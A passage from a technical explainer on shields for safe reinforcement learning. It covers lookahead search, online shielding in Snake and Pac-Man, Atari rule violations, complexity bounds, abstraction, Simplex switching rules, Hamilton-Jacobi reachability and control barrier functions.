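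Under this provision, once the real environment contradicts the abstraction, the shield enters a state where the agent has already won, so it allows every action. A shield built exactly this way stops protecting the agent from then on. Designers can treat that state as an alarm and hand control to a fallback, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after that.

For the tank, the game produces the upper threshold of 93 litres and a lower one. When the water gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Up to 3 litres can flow out before the valve may open again, so closing it at 4 litres leaves at least 1 litre in the tank. The computation took less than a second.

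The learning agent should also receive the shield's internal state. A driver who sees only distance and speed would find that the car with the delicate brakes has different options in situations that look identical. The proof that learning still converges relies on the agent being able to tell these situations apart. Simple rules such as "never enter this cell" don't need any memory.

Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments were small enough for an ordinary desktop computer to compute the shields exactly. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on any of four bombs for more than two consecutive steps. The bomb rule needs a counter like the one for the brakes. This shield took 2 seconds to compute. In a 15-by-9 grid, the robot had to avoid walls and another robot circling the centre, and the shield took 0.6 seconds. In both grids,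 only unshielded agents ever finished an attempt with a negative total reward. The abstractions described these grids precisely, so the experiments did not test shielding with a crude model.

Their driving simulation used a much rougher model. The car moved 3 pixels per step in an area of 480 by 480 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The policy, a neural network, received the car's position and heading, but the shield received only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. With only this information, the shield prevented every crash, and it took 2 seconds to compute. At its sharpest turn, the car follows a circle with a radius of about 23 pixels, so a 60-pixel warning gave it enough room that the designers could leave almost everything else out of the model.

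### Searching forwards from the present state

A backward search covers the whole model, including states that the agent will never visit. A forward search starts from the current state and follows the possible futures for a fixed number of steps. Let $\mathrm{ok}_0(s)$ mean that $s$ is not unsafe. For $k \ge 1$, $\mathrm{ok}_k(s)$ holds if $s$ is not unsafe and the agent has an action after which $\mathrm{ok}_{k-1}$ holds for every possible next state. A shield with a lookahead of $k$ allows an action if $\mathrm{ok}_{k-1}$ holds for every possible next state.

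For the car with 9 cells left at speed 3, a 3-step search allows the acceleration because the car can then brake twice without hitting the wall. It ends with no cells left and a speed of 2. A 4-step search rejects the acceleration because it includes the next move, which hits the wall. In general, a search of $k$ steps rejects exactly the actions that could lead to a state from the first $k-1$ rounds of the backward algorithm. Here the acceleration leads to the state with 5 cells left at speed 4, which joined $D$ in round 3, so the search needs four steps to reject it.

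The faster the car can go, the further ahead the shield has to search. It must search $v$ steps ahead to detect every fatal acceleration to speed $v$.

A short search can still give a lasting guarantee if every branch it relies on ends in a set of states already known to be safe for ever. The states in which a car is stationary form one such set, because the car can stay where it is. The shield then checks whether the car can stop safely within $k$ steps, instead of whether it can avoid a crash for $k$ steps.

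With this condition, the search blocks the fatal acceleration at any lookahead, because no sequence of actions stops the car in time. Too little lookahead now makes the car slower than necessary instead of unsafe. For example, with 9 cells left and three steps of lookahead, the shield allows braking, since the car can slow to 2, 1 and 0. It blocks holding speed 3, because stopping would then take four steps, even though there is plenty of room. A fourth step of lookahead removes this restriction.

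The guarantee lasts because each allowed action comes with a plan that reaches the safe set whatever the environment does. After the action, the rest of the plan is still available, so the shield always has a safe action to allow. Once the plan is complete, the agent is in the safe set and can stay there. A few states with an obvious way of staying safe are enough for this set, so the shield doesn't need the whole winning region, which may be infeasible to compute. Similarly, a chess program can stop searching when it reaches a solved endgame position.

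*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes model predictive shielding, a version that engineers use for continuous motion. It needs less computation because it tests a single prepared safe policy instead of searching through all possible plans. If that policy could still reach the safe set within $k$ steps after the proposed action, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the safe policy takes over. Testing only one policy gives the learned policy less freedom, because the shield may override an action that some other plan would have made safe.

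### Computing the next decision on the way

Forward search has to finish before the agent acts. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) gain time by starting the search before the agent reaches its next decision. In their example, a service robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. Meanwhile, the shield analyses every direction the robot could take there. Other robots are also moving, so the analysis has to cover all the positions they might have reached by then. If one of them commits to a route early, the shield can recalculate with less uncertainty.

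For each upcoming decision, the shield builds a small MDP of the near future and calculates the lowest collision risk the agent could achieve after each option. It compares these risks with one another instead of with a fixed limit. If the safest option has risk $r^*$, the shield allows an option with risk $r$ when

$$\delta r \le r^*,$$

where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one corridor carries a 2% risk and another 5%. With $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the first, and with $\delta = 0.4$ it allows both. The safest option always remains available, so the agent can never get stuck without an action. But the rule doesn't limit the risk itself. If the best corridor carries a 40% risk, the shield still allows it. And if one corridor has no risk at all, the shield blocks every other corridor that has any, however small, unless $\delta$ is 0.

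Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors and tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its colour. The shield has to keep its snake from colliding with the other. In 200 computations for each setting, looking ahead up to 17 steps always took less than a second. Looking ahead 20 steps took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds and the worst cases took minutes. That is too slow for Snake but might suit a factory where a robot's tasks last several minutes.

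By comparison, an earlier offline shield for a similar setting, with a lookahead of only 10, took about six hours to compute on a laptop. The offline computation covers every state once, while the online one starts again at each decision, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Online shielding is worthwhile when the agent visits only a small part of a large environment.

With a lookahead of 15, the shielded snake never lost through a collision during training. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield on, while an unshielded agent won 54. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* adds a test of four neural network policies, trained with various shields or none, that each played 1,000 games. They won between 698 and 870 games without a shield and between 906 and 925 with one. The shielded snakes lost only when their opponent finished its apples first. In another experiment, a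 very strict shield reduced the agent's reward somewhat during training because it kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, giving the opponent time to eat its own.

These results are not an absolute guarantee. The shield may not finish on time, so the agent must be able to wait. The car approaching the wall is a poor candidate because it has to decide at every step and cannot pause. The lookahead is also finite and doesn't have to end in a known safe set, so the agent may enter a situation where every option is dangerous. As a rule of thumb, the lookahead should exceed the number of steps between any two consecutive decisions.

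### The Atari study

Forward search does not need a written model of the environment if a program can simulate it. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) used an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 games console. Nobody had a usable formal description of the games, but the emulator can try a sequence of moves and then return to the present state. The best game-playing agents available at the time came from training methods published between 2015 and 2018, so the study's failure rates describe that generation of agents.

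For about 30 games, the researchers wrote rules such as not losing a life, not letting a gun overheat and not missing all the pins in bowling. They called their choice of rules highly subjective. They detected violations from the score, the number of lives and, for some rules, the colours of particular pixels. They considered the pixel checks the most prone to mistakes.

They first tested the agents without a shield. The full version of their paper covers 43 rules and seven agents trained with five methods (A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow). Each game began with one of 30 periods of inactivity, after which both the game and the agent were deterministic. One run from each start therefore covered everything that could happen in this set-up, though not in versions of the games that add randomness later. Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule passed all 30 runs. Twenty-four of the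 rules were broken by every agent, and only 4 were kept by all seven.

Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but no training method reached a safety score of 50%. Some failures were elementary. In the game Assault, all the agents let the gun overheat, which loses a life, even though the player can prevent this by briefly not firing when the heat bar is nearly full.

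The shield searches a fixed number of steps ahead and blocks any action that has no safe continuation of that length. If several actions remain, it takes the one the agent ranks highest. The console has 18 possible actions, so there are 5,832 sequences of three actions and almost 1.9 million of five. The shield usually avoids most of this work by first checking what the agent would do on its own and trying alternatives only if that leads to a violation.

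The conference version of the study covers 42 rules and six agents. It calls a rule *minimal* if an agent acting at random follows it more than half the time, *shallow* if following it requires no planning, and *difficult* otherwise. The table shows how many rules every agent broke, with and without the shield.

| Kind of rule | Rules | Broken by all agents, no shield | Broken by all agents, with shield |
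|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shallow | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difficult | 34 | 23 | 22 |
| All | 42 | 24 | 22 |

A shield with a three-step lookahead was enough to make every agent keep all the shallow rules. The shield also helped with some difficult rules that an agent already kept in most of its runs, but it could not enforce most of the difficult rules. In the full version, the researchers tested a five-step lookahead on two agents. With or without the shield, the DQN agent broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, and the IQN agent broke 21.

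In Bowling, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss. A search through 100 steps with 18 actions at each step would have to check more than $10^{125}$ sequences in the worst case. A slightly longer search would still end before the miss, just as the 3-step search for the car was no use until it was extended to a fourth step.

The Atari shield also lacks a safe set at the end of its search. If it finds no safe continuation, it returns control to the original policy. This would be a bad choice for the car with 5 cells left at speed 4, because a policy that held its speed would hit the wall at speed 4, while full braking would reduce the impact to speed 1. The shield would still count as correct under the researchers' definition of bounded safety, which requires nothing of the shield once every continuation is unsafe.

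The shielded agents scored only slightly higher on average than the unshielded ones. The researchers suggest that this small difference could explain the violations, since training does little to prevent an agent from breaking a rule if doing so barely lowers its reward.

Later work tried to look further ahead without enumerating every sequence. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with DreamerV2, a neural network that learns to predict how a game continues. It also adds a backup policy trained to avoid violations, which gives the shield a better fallback than the original policy. Other networks estimate the danger beyond the end of the simulated future. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that simulating for longer would not work because the learned model's small errors accumulate with every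 step. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the classical shields assume a fully known model of everything relevant to safety. The newer shields drop this assumption, but they estimate danger from samples of a learned model, so they can offer at most a statistical guarantee.

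## Why the cost grows exponentially

The backward algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of states and transitions. Designers usually describe an environment with variables, such as a drone's position, its battery charge and whether a gate is open, and every combination of values is a separate state. Each extra yes/no variable doubles the number of states, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty such variables give $2^{30}$ states, about a billion, and 100 give about $10^{30}$.

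A list of the doomed states, at one bit per state, takes up about 134 megabytes for 30 binary variables, which any laptop can hold. For 100 variables, a computer that processed a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all. Adding moving objects also multiplies the number of states. One drone on a grid of 100 cells has 100 possible positions, but six drones have $100^6$, or a trillion, possible combinations of positions.

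Forward search ignores states that the agent can't reach soon, but the number of action sequences it has to check grows exponentially with the lookahead. The Atari console has 18 actions, so there are $18^{10}$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{12}$, sequences of ten steps. Checking them all at a million per second would take 41 days. If the environment can respond to each action in two ways, the number rises to about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$.

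A search can often stop early when it finds a safe continuation, and it can store results for states it reaches more than once. The car approaching the wall has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of ten actions but only 50 states, so a search that stores results needs little computation. In an environment with 100 variables, most sequences may lead to different states, so storing results saves little computation.

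### What complexity theory proves

Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could avoid this growth altogether. For several of the problems behind shields, mathematicians have proved that none can.

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how much time or memory they need as the input gets longer. *Exponential time* contains the problems that a computer can solve in about $2^n$ steps for an input of length $n$ (strictly, $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$). *Doubly exponential time* allows about $2^{2^n}$ steps. *Polynomial space* limits memory to a polynomial in $n$ but doesn't limit time. *NP* contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it with little extra work, so it is among the hardest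 problems in the class. An *undecidable* problem has no algorithm that answers every case correctly.

Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. A problem that is complete for exponential time therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe the same is true of problems complete for NP or polynomial space, but nobody has proved it.

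| Problem | Result | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a game whose states are settings of yes/no variables | complete for exponential time | unconditional |
| The same game over a limited number of moves | complete for polynomial space | depends on a conjecture |
| Building a controller from linear temporal logic | complete for doubly exponential time | unconditional |
| Chess on an $n \times n$ board, with no limit on the length of a game | complete for exponential time | unconditional |
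| Go on an $n \times n$ board, with the simple ko rule | complete for exponential time | unconditional |
| Verifying a network of ReLU neurons | complete for NP | depends on a conjecture |
| Planning under partial observation, for a given chance of success over unlimited time | undecidable | unconditional |

A shield with an absolute guarantee has to solve a game of the kind in the top row. Stockmeyer and Chandra proved in 1979 that such games are complete for exponential time, so the backward algorithm's exponential running time comes from the difficulty of the problem itself.

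Rules written in linear temporal logic can add a second exponential. If a rule depends on what a pump did exactly 20 steps ago, the shield has to store the pump's last 20 settings, which have about a million combinations. In general, a formula of length $n$ can create roughly $2^n$ combinations of obligations still to be met, and the automaton may need a separate state for every set of these combinations, or $2^{2^n}$ states. For $n = 5$ this is about 4 billion, and for $n = 6$ about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that this doubly exponential growth is unavoidable for some specifications. The rule about overheating brakes is far from this worst case because its automaton only counts to three.

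The results on board games depend on the exact rules. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof for chess (1981) assumes that a game can go on indefinitely. If a rule such as the fifty-move rule keeps the length of a game polynomial in the size of the board, polynomial space is enough to determine who wins. Robson's proof for Go (1983) uses a ko rule that forbids only the immediate recapture of a stone, and it doesn't carry over to rules that forbid repeating any earlier position. Neither proof applies to a board of fixed size, because complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed grows with the board.

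A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and a network with 32 of them has up to 2^32, or about 4 billion, on/off patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input to such a network leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A fast method might exist if P = NP, but most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP.

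Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved the undecidability result, which holds even for an agent that observes nothing. It applies to probabilities over unlimited time, though. If the number of steps is fixed, the problem is decidable because there are only finitely many plans to compare. An absolute guarantee is also computable, because the shield can track the set of states the agent might be in. However, $n$ states form up to $2^n - 1$ such sets. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that most verification problems are undecidable in distributed systems, which makes shields for several agents difficult.

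### Are ordinary problems easier?

These theorems concern the hardest inputs of each length, which an engineer may never meet. For the car approaching the wall, one short formula separates safe states from doomed ones, however many states there are. Many practical environments have structure that a method could exploit in the same way, though the benefit varies and some shortcuts weaken the guarantee.

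The simplest shortcut is to leave out variables that don't affect safety. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues tried this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020) on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The agent earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and it lost 1 point at each step and 500 if a ghost caught it.

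A full model of a maze like Pac-Man's has to record which dots are left, which gives about $10^{50}$ states. The dots matter for the score but not for whether a ghost catches the agent, and leaving them out reduces the model to about $10^{12}$ states. Removing about 126 yes/no variables would be expected to give this reduction by a factor of $10^{38}$.

Omitting variables does not weaken the guarantee if they affect neither how the other variables change nor which states are unsafe. In the original arcade game, one of the ghosts speeds up when few dots are left, so a shield for that game could not ignore the dots entirely.

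Even $10^{12}$ states were too many to analyse at once. Jansen and colleagues therefore limited the lookahead to ten steps and computed the shield separately for each decision, which left models of about a million states. They also ignored ghosts too far away to reach the agent within those ten steps. The table shows the results over 300 training games in each maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score, unshielded | Average score, shielded | Games won, unshielded | Games won, shielded |
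|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The times are for one processor core, and several cores can share the work. The largest maze took 269,426 calculations. The shield raised the average score there by almost 470 points, but the agent never cleared the maze. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, ten steps of lookahead are too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the agent. Limiting the lookahead made the computation feasible but removed much of the protection.

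The guarantee was weak in other ways too. The shield used the relative rule from the Snake experiments, which sets no fixed limit on the risk, and it became more lenient when the agent stopped making progress. The calculated risks were only as accurate as the estimates of the ghosts' behaviour, which came from observations in smaller mazes.

In a second experiment, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. The shield was active only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Without a shield, the forklift completed its task in 16% of the training runs. Shielding two crossings raised this to 31%, four to 59% and eight to 71%, and shielding more made little difference. Shielding only the busiest crossings is a sensible use of limited computing time, but it provides no guarantee at the others.

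### Merging states

Designers can also leave out details that do matter for safety if the model allows for every value those details could have, which makes it a sound abstraction.

Suppose the shield for the car receives the distance to the wall only in bands of three cells: 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 8 and 9 to 11. The model then has a third as many states. If a move could lead from one band into either of two others, depending on the exact distance, the model includes both outcomes. A band counts as unsafe at a given speed if any distance in it is unsafe at that speed.

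With 9 cells left at speed 3, this shield allows the car to hold its speed. With 10 cells left at speed 3, it blocks accelerating, even though that would leave exactly the 6 cells the car needs to stop from speed 4. It does so because 9 and 10 cells fall in the same band, and accelerating with 9 cells left would cause a crash. If a designer modeled each band using only its longest distance instead of every distance in it, the model would be unsound and its shield would allow the car to crash.

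The safety proof holds for the real system because every real move has a counterpart in the abstract model. As long as the abstract state stays in the winning region, the real state is safe. But if the bands are too wide, the winning region may shrink until it allows little or no useful behaviour.

### Storing formulas instead of lists

*Symbolic* methods keep every state, but they store a formula that describes a whole set instead of listing its states one by one. With 100 yes/no variables, about $6 \times 10^{29}$ states have "yes" as the first variable, but the formula for that set needs only one symbol. The backward algorithm can work directly on these formulas, and each round turns the formula for the current doomed states into one for the next, larger set. Nothing is approximated, so the guarantee is unchanged.

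A common format is the binary decision diagram (BDD), which tests the variables in sequence and merges branches that continue identically. How much it saves can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the model gives the position of each of two drones as a 20-digit binary number, and the drones collide if the numbers are equal. A diagram that tests the first digit of both numbers, then the second digit of both, and so on has about 60 nodes. A diagram that tests all the digits of one number before the other has about 3 million, because it needs a separate branch for every possible value of the first number.

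No format can describe every set of states compactly, because 100 yes/no variables give $2^{2^{100}}$ possible sets and there are far too few short formulas to cover them all. Symbolic methods therefore help when the doomed states form a regular pattern, but designers often can't tell whether such a pattern exists until they try the method.

### Solving the parts separately

Another way to reduce the cost is to calculate the risk from each moving object separately. For one agent and four ghosts in a maze with 100 cells, four models of $100^2$ states replace one model of $100^5$. Jansen and colleagues did this for Pac-Man and then combined the results. If the agent has a 10% risk of meeting one ghost and a 20% risk of meeting another, and the two events are independent, the total risk is

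$$1 - (1 - 0.1)(1 - 0.2) = 28\%.$$

But each of these figures is the lowest risk the agent could achieve against that ghost alone, and the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another. If ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor, the agent could avoid the left one by running right and the right one by running left. Both separate risks are close to zero, so the combined figure is too, even though the ghosts are certain to catch the agent. The calculation is reliable only if a single plan achieves the lowest risk against all the ghosts at once. Otherwise it can understate the danger, and the guarantee no longer holds.

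The same problem arises if designers compute a shield for each requirement and combine them later, but there is an exact remedy for absolute guarantees. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) apply this remedy to a robot that detects obstacles only at close range. The shield's map is a square centred on the robot, with 400 cells in the coarsest version. Any combination of cells may contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every combination would mean computing $2^{400}$ shields, or about $10^{120}$. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield per cell in advance and, at each step, combine the shields for the occupied cells.

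The combined shield first keeps only the actions that all the individual shields allow. Suppose a corridor forks, the robot cannot turn around, and a different obstacle blocks each branch. Each shield accounts for only one obstacle, so it lets the robot enter the corridor because it treats the other branch as free. At the fork, no action satisfies both shields. The algorithm therefore marks the fork as doomed and works backwards from it, as in the ordinary backward search, until every remaining state has an allowed action.

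Corsi and colleagues prove that the result is as permissive as a shield computed from scratch for all the requirements together. It is usually faster to compute, because the individual shields have already eliminated many actions. The worst case is still exponential in the number of variables, because each individual shield covers the robot's whole state space.

The simulated robot's state was two coordinates and a heading, which the finest grid divided into tens of thousands of states. Preparing the shields for this grid took 19 minutes on a personal computer. Combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. But the robot moved in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot of this kind would often have to wait for its shield.

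The robot never hit an obstacle, although it sometimes got stuck. To make sure the next shield would also have a safe action, the researchers treated everything outside the map as an obstacle. This works if the obstacles don't move and the free space that the previous shield relied on is still on the next map. That space can drop off the map, because the map moves with the robot and loses the area behind it.

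Several shielded agents can also divide up the work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* cites a method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2025) in which one agent's shield relies on assumptions about the other agents, which their shields enforce. The guarantee then depends on all the shields staying on.

### Checking the network in advance

All these methods reduce the computation needed to construct the shield, but running it can also take a lot of computation. With continuous inputs, there may be no finite table of allowed actions, so the shield has to solve a set of constraints at each step. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this computation by identifying in advance where a particular network is safe without a shield.

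In one study, researchers trained more than 250 agents to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world without touching walls or obstacles. The five best succeeded in about 95% of attempts and had no collisions in 100 random trials. A verification program nevertheless found inputs for which each of the five would move into an obstacle. A shield prevented this, but it made the agents 31 to 40 times slower, even though it changed only 5 to 11% of their actions. Computing the shield had taken less than 3 seconds.

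The new method divides the network's possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which regions are safe. Samples can miss a dangerous input, so a verifier then checks every region that appears safe and moves any with a counterexample to the unsafe group. In a typical case this group had about 60,000 regions, and searching them at every step would have been slow. The method therefore merges neighbouring regions, even if this puts some safe inputs in the unsafe group. The shield then runs more often than necessary, but this doesn't affect safety.

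The shield then had to run at only 29 to 45% of steps, but the agents were still 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. Verifying each network took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors, even though the networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 ReLU neurons. For a robot navigation task, where the networks had two layers of 32 neurons, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time. The shield ran at only 1.3% of steps for one of these networks, but the guarantee for this task is only statistical because it rests on samples.

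Corsi and colleagues also tried to simplify the list of unsafe regions with symbolic formulas. Checking the simplified formulas was slightly slower than checking the original regions, so they left this step out of their measurements.

This saves computation, but unlike with the other methods, the guarantee doesn't cover every policy, and the network must be verified again after retraining. The agents in the simple world could also make moves as short as they liked, so it was enough to verify that no move was longer than the distance to the obstacle ahead. For the car, the verifier would have to prove that the network never puts the car in a doomed state, which requires computing the doomed states first.

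### What current tools can handle

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the current limit at billions of states and warns that real applications may need far more. The figure comes from the work of Jansen and colleagues, who searched many models of about a million states, with a lookahead of ten steps, rather than a single model with billions. We therefore can't infer much from it about how large a model can be when a shield must give an absolute guarantee with no time limit.

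Tempest's developers know of no other available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes the 2026 version, which adds reliable calculations for games that combine chance with an opponent. Earlier versions could compute shields for these games but didn't guarantee that the calculated risks were correct, so a shield could allow too much risk even if the model was accurate.

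The 2026 version still stores every state individually, which its developers say restricts shielding to small state spaces. At 16 bytes per transition, a model with a billion states and ten transitions from each would need about 160 gigabytes of memory, and each additional yes/no variable would double that. The developers plan to add symbolic methods.

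## Guarantees for physical systems with continuous motion

Exact search requires a finite list of states, but a moving car has infinitely many possible states because its speed and its distance from a wall are real numbers. Designers can group the values into bands, but a band may contain both safe states and states from which a crash is unavoidable, and the number of band combinations grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Control engineers usually work with a set of safe states instead of a list, often describing the set with a formula, and prove that a controller can always keep the system inside it.

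Take a car that is $d$ metres from a wall and moving towards it at $v$ m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most $b$ m/s². If it brakes as hard as possible, it travels $v^2/(2b)$ metres before it stops. The room left over is

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With $b = 5$, $v = 10$ and $d = 12$, the car needs 10 metres to stop, so $h = 2$. States with $h \ge 0$ are safe, and states with $h < 0$ are doomed or already unsafe. The stopping formula for the car that moved in whole cells divided states in a similar way.

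Hobbs, Mote and colleagues derive the same set in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers. Control engineers call any set that the system can stay inside forever a *safe set*. The largest safe set is the continuous counterpart of the winning region.

Checking infinitely many states is possible because a car cannot jump. To leave the set it has to cross the boundary, where $h = 0$. Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues use for this purpose, says that under mild smoothness conditions a controller keeps the system inside exactly when $h$ is not falling at any point on the boundary. If $u$ is how hard the car brakes, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed at rate $u$, so

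$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v\,u}{b}.$$

Full braking, $u = b$, makes this zero. The car uses up distance exactly as fast as it shortens its stopping distance, so $h$ stays constant. This calculation covers every state on the boundary. It assumes that the brakes actually deliver 5 m/s², as does everything else about this car below.

For a car approaching a wall, a formula for $h$ follows from high-school physics. An aircraft's motion takes eight or more numbers to describe, and usually no such formula is available. The methods below differ mainly in where the safe set comes from.

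### A verified backup and a rule for switching

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes one solution, the Simplex architecture, which runs two controllers side by side. One performs well but may be too complex to verify, the other is simple enough to prove safe, and a switch selects which one is in control. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the combined system as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one. When the complex controller is a neural network, this is a post-posed shield whose fallback is an entire controller. Engineers call such arrangements *runtime assurance*.

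The engineers who verify the backup controller also have to supply the safe set. They need a model of how the system moves under the backup to work out the *recoverable set*, the states from which the backup keeps the system safe forever. They don't need to know anything about the policy.

Safety depends heavily on the switching rule. A common rule simulates the policy for a fixed time and hands over to the backup if the simulation reaches an unsafe state. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can hand over too late. If the car is coasting towards the wall at 20 m/s and the switch looks one second ahead, it hands over when the wall is 20 metres away. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 14 m/s. At 10 m/s the same switch hands over at 10 metres, which is just enough,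 so tests at low speed would not reveal the problem. Two seconds of lookahead would be enough at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s.

Some designers replace the single simulation with a calculation of all the states the policy could reach, given uncertainty about the current state. The problem remains, because the rule still checks whether the policy is about to crash, not whether the backup could still prevent a crash. The safe rule is to let the policy act only if the next state lies in the recoverable set. Miller and colleagues prove that this rule is safe if the system starts in the recoverable set, using the same step-by-step argument as for the winning region.

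The safe rule can also be too strict, because the recoverable set is defined for one particular backup controller. If the backup can only brake in a straight line, the switch will stop a policy from swerving around an obstacle, even if the swerve would have succeeded. Some of this strictness comes from treating the policy as unknown, since the switch can safely allow the swerve only if somebody has shown that the policy will complete it.

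The experiments support the criticism of lookahead switches less clearly than the argument does. Miller and colleagues simulated vehicles that follow a leader without getting too close. Of 25 test runs with lookahead switches, 3 included a violation, all in a cruise-control task. This is puzzling because it was the only task for which the researchers had worked out the recoverable set, and they say they used it. Perhaps the car started outside that set, a case the proof does not cover. In a separate test of 100 randomised runs per task, the switch based on reachable states had no violations.

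Simplex also needs a rule for returning control to the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *latched* from unlatched systems. In a latched system, the backup keeps control until a stated release condition holds, while an unlatched system returns control as soon as the state is back in the safe set. Unlatched switching leaves the policy more freedom, but it may switch back and forth between the two controllers near the boundary.

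### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids depending on one backup controller by calculating what the best possible controller could achieve. The designers supply a function $\ell(x)$ that measures how far state $x$ is from breaking a rule and is negative once the rule is broken. For the car, $\ell$ is the distance $d$. The *value function* $V(x)$ is the smallest $\ell$ that the system will ever reach from $x$ if the controller keeps $\ell$ as large as it can under the worst possible disturbance, such as wind.

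For the car at 12 metres and 10 m/s, $V = 2$, because with full braking it comes to rest 2 metres from the wall. The value function of this car is therefore the $h$ above. The method would have found it without anyone knowing the stopping formula, by starting from $V_0 = \ell$ and repeating

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_k(x')\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the control, $w$ the disturbance and $x'$ the state a short time later. This is the backward algorithm with distances in place of marks. As the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, from which the method takes its name. Without disturbances it settles at

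$$\min\Big\{\ell(x) - V(x),\ \max_u \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u)\Big\} = 0,$$

where $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes, so that $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes. Either the system is already as close to trouble as it will get, or the best control holds $V$ constant. For the moving car it is the latter, since full braking keeps $V$ at 2.

The designers must know the equations of motion, the limits on the controls and the largest disturbance. They don't have to propose a safe set, because the states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest one. A shield can then let the policy act while $V$ is well above zero and impose the best control when $V$ approaches zero.

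Solvers usually store $V$ on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points for each dimension, the car's two dimensions give 10,000 points. Four dimensions give 100 million, which take up 0.8 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. A simplified model of an F-16 has eight dimensions, and its grid would take up 80,000 terabytes. A small drone with four rotors has 13 (three each for position, velocity and rotation rate, and four for orientation), which makes $10^{26}$ points. The solver also interpolates between grid points, which makes the result slightly inexact, so a strict guarantee needs a margin for numerical error.

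Computing a safe set on a grid is still useful within its range. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies a related method to a simulated aircraft flying at several times the speed of sound. Rastgoftar divides the aircraft's four-dimensional state into bins by altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass, which falls as the engine burns fuel. Before training, an algorithm removes every action that would break a hard limit or lead to a bin from which the aircraft could not stay within the limits. The agent chooses only among the remaining actions, during and after training.

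Rastgoftar's guarantee is that the binned model stays within the allowed bins. This applies to the continuous aircraft only if the binned model is a sound abstraction, which requires it to include every move the aircraft could make from every state in a bin.

### Control barrier functions

A shield that does nothing until the boundary and then brakes with full force is hard on passengers and machinery. A *control barrier function* lets the shield step in gradually. It is a function $h$ that is non-negative exactly on the safe set and for which, at every state in that set, some permitted control satisfies

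$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

The *rate constant* $\alpha$ sets how quickly the system may use up its remaining margin. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall fast, closer in it must fall more slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. If the inequality holds at every moment, then

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t},$$

so a margin that starts positive can shrink towards zero but never reach it.

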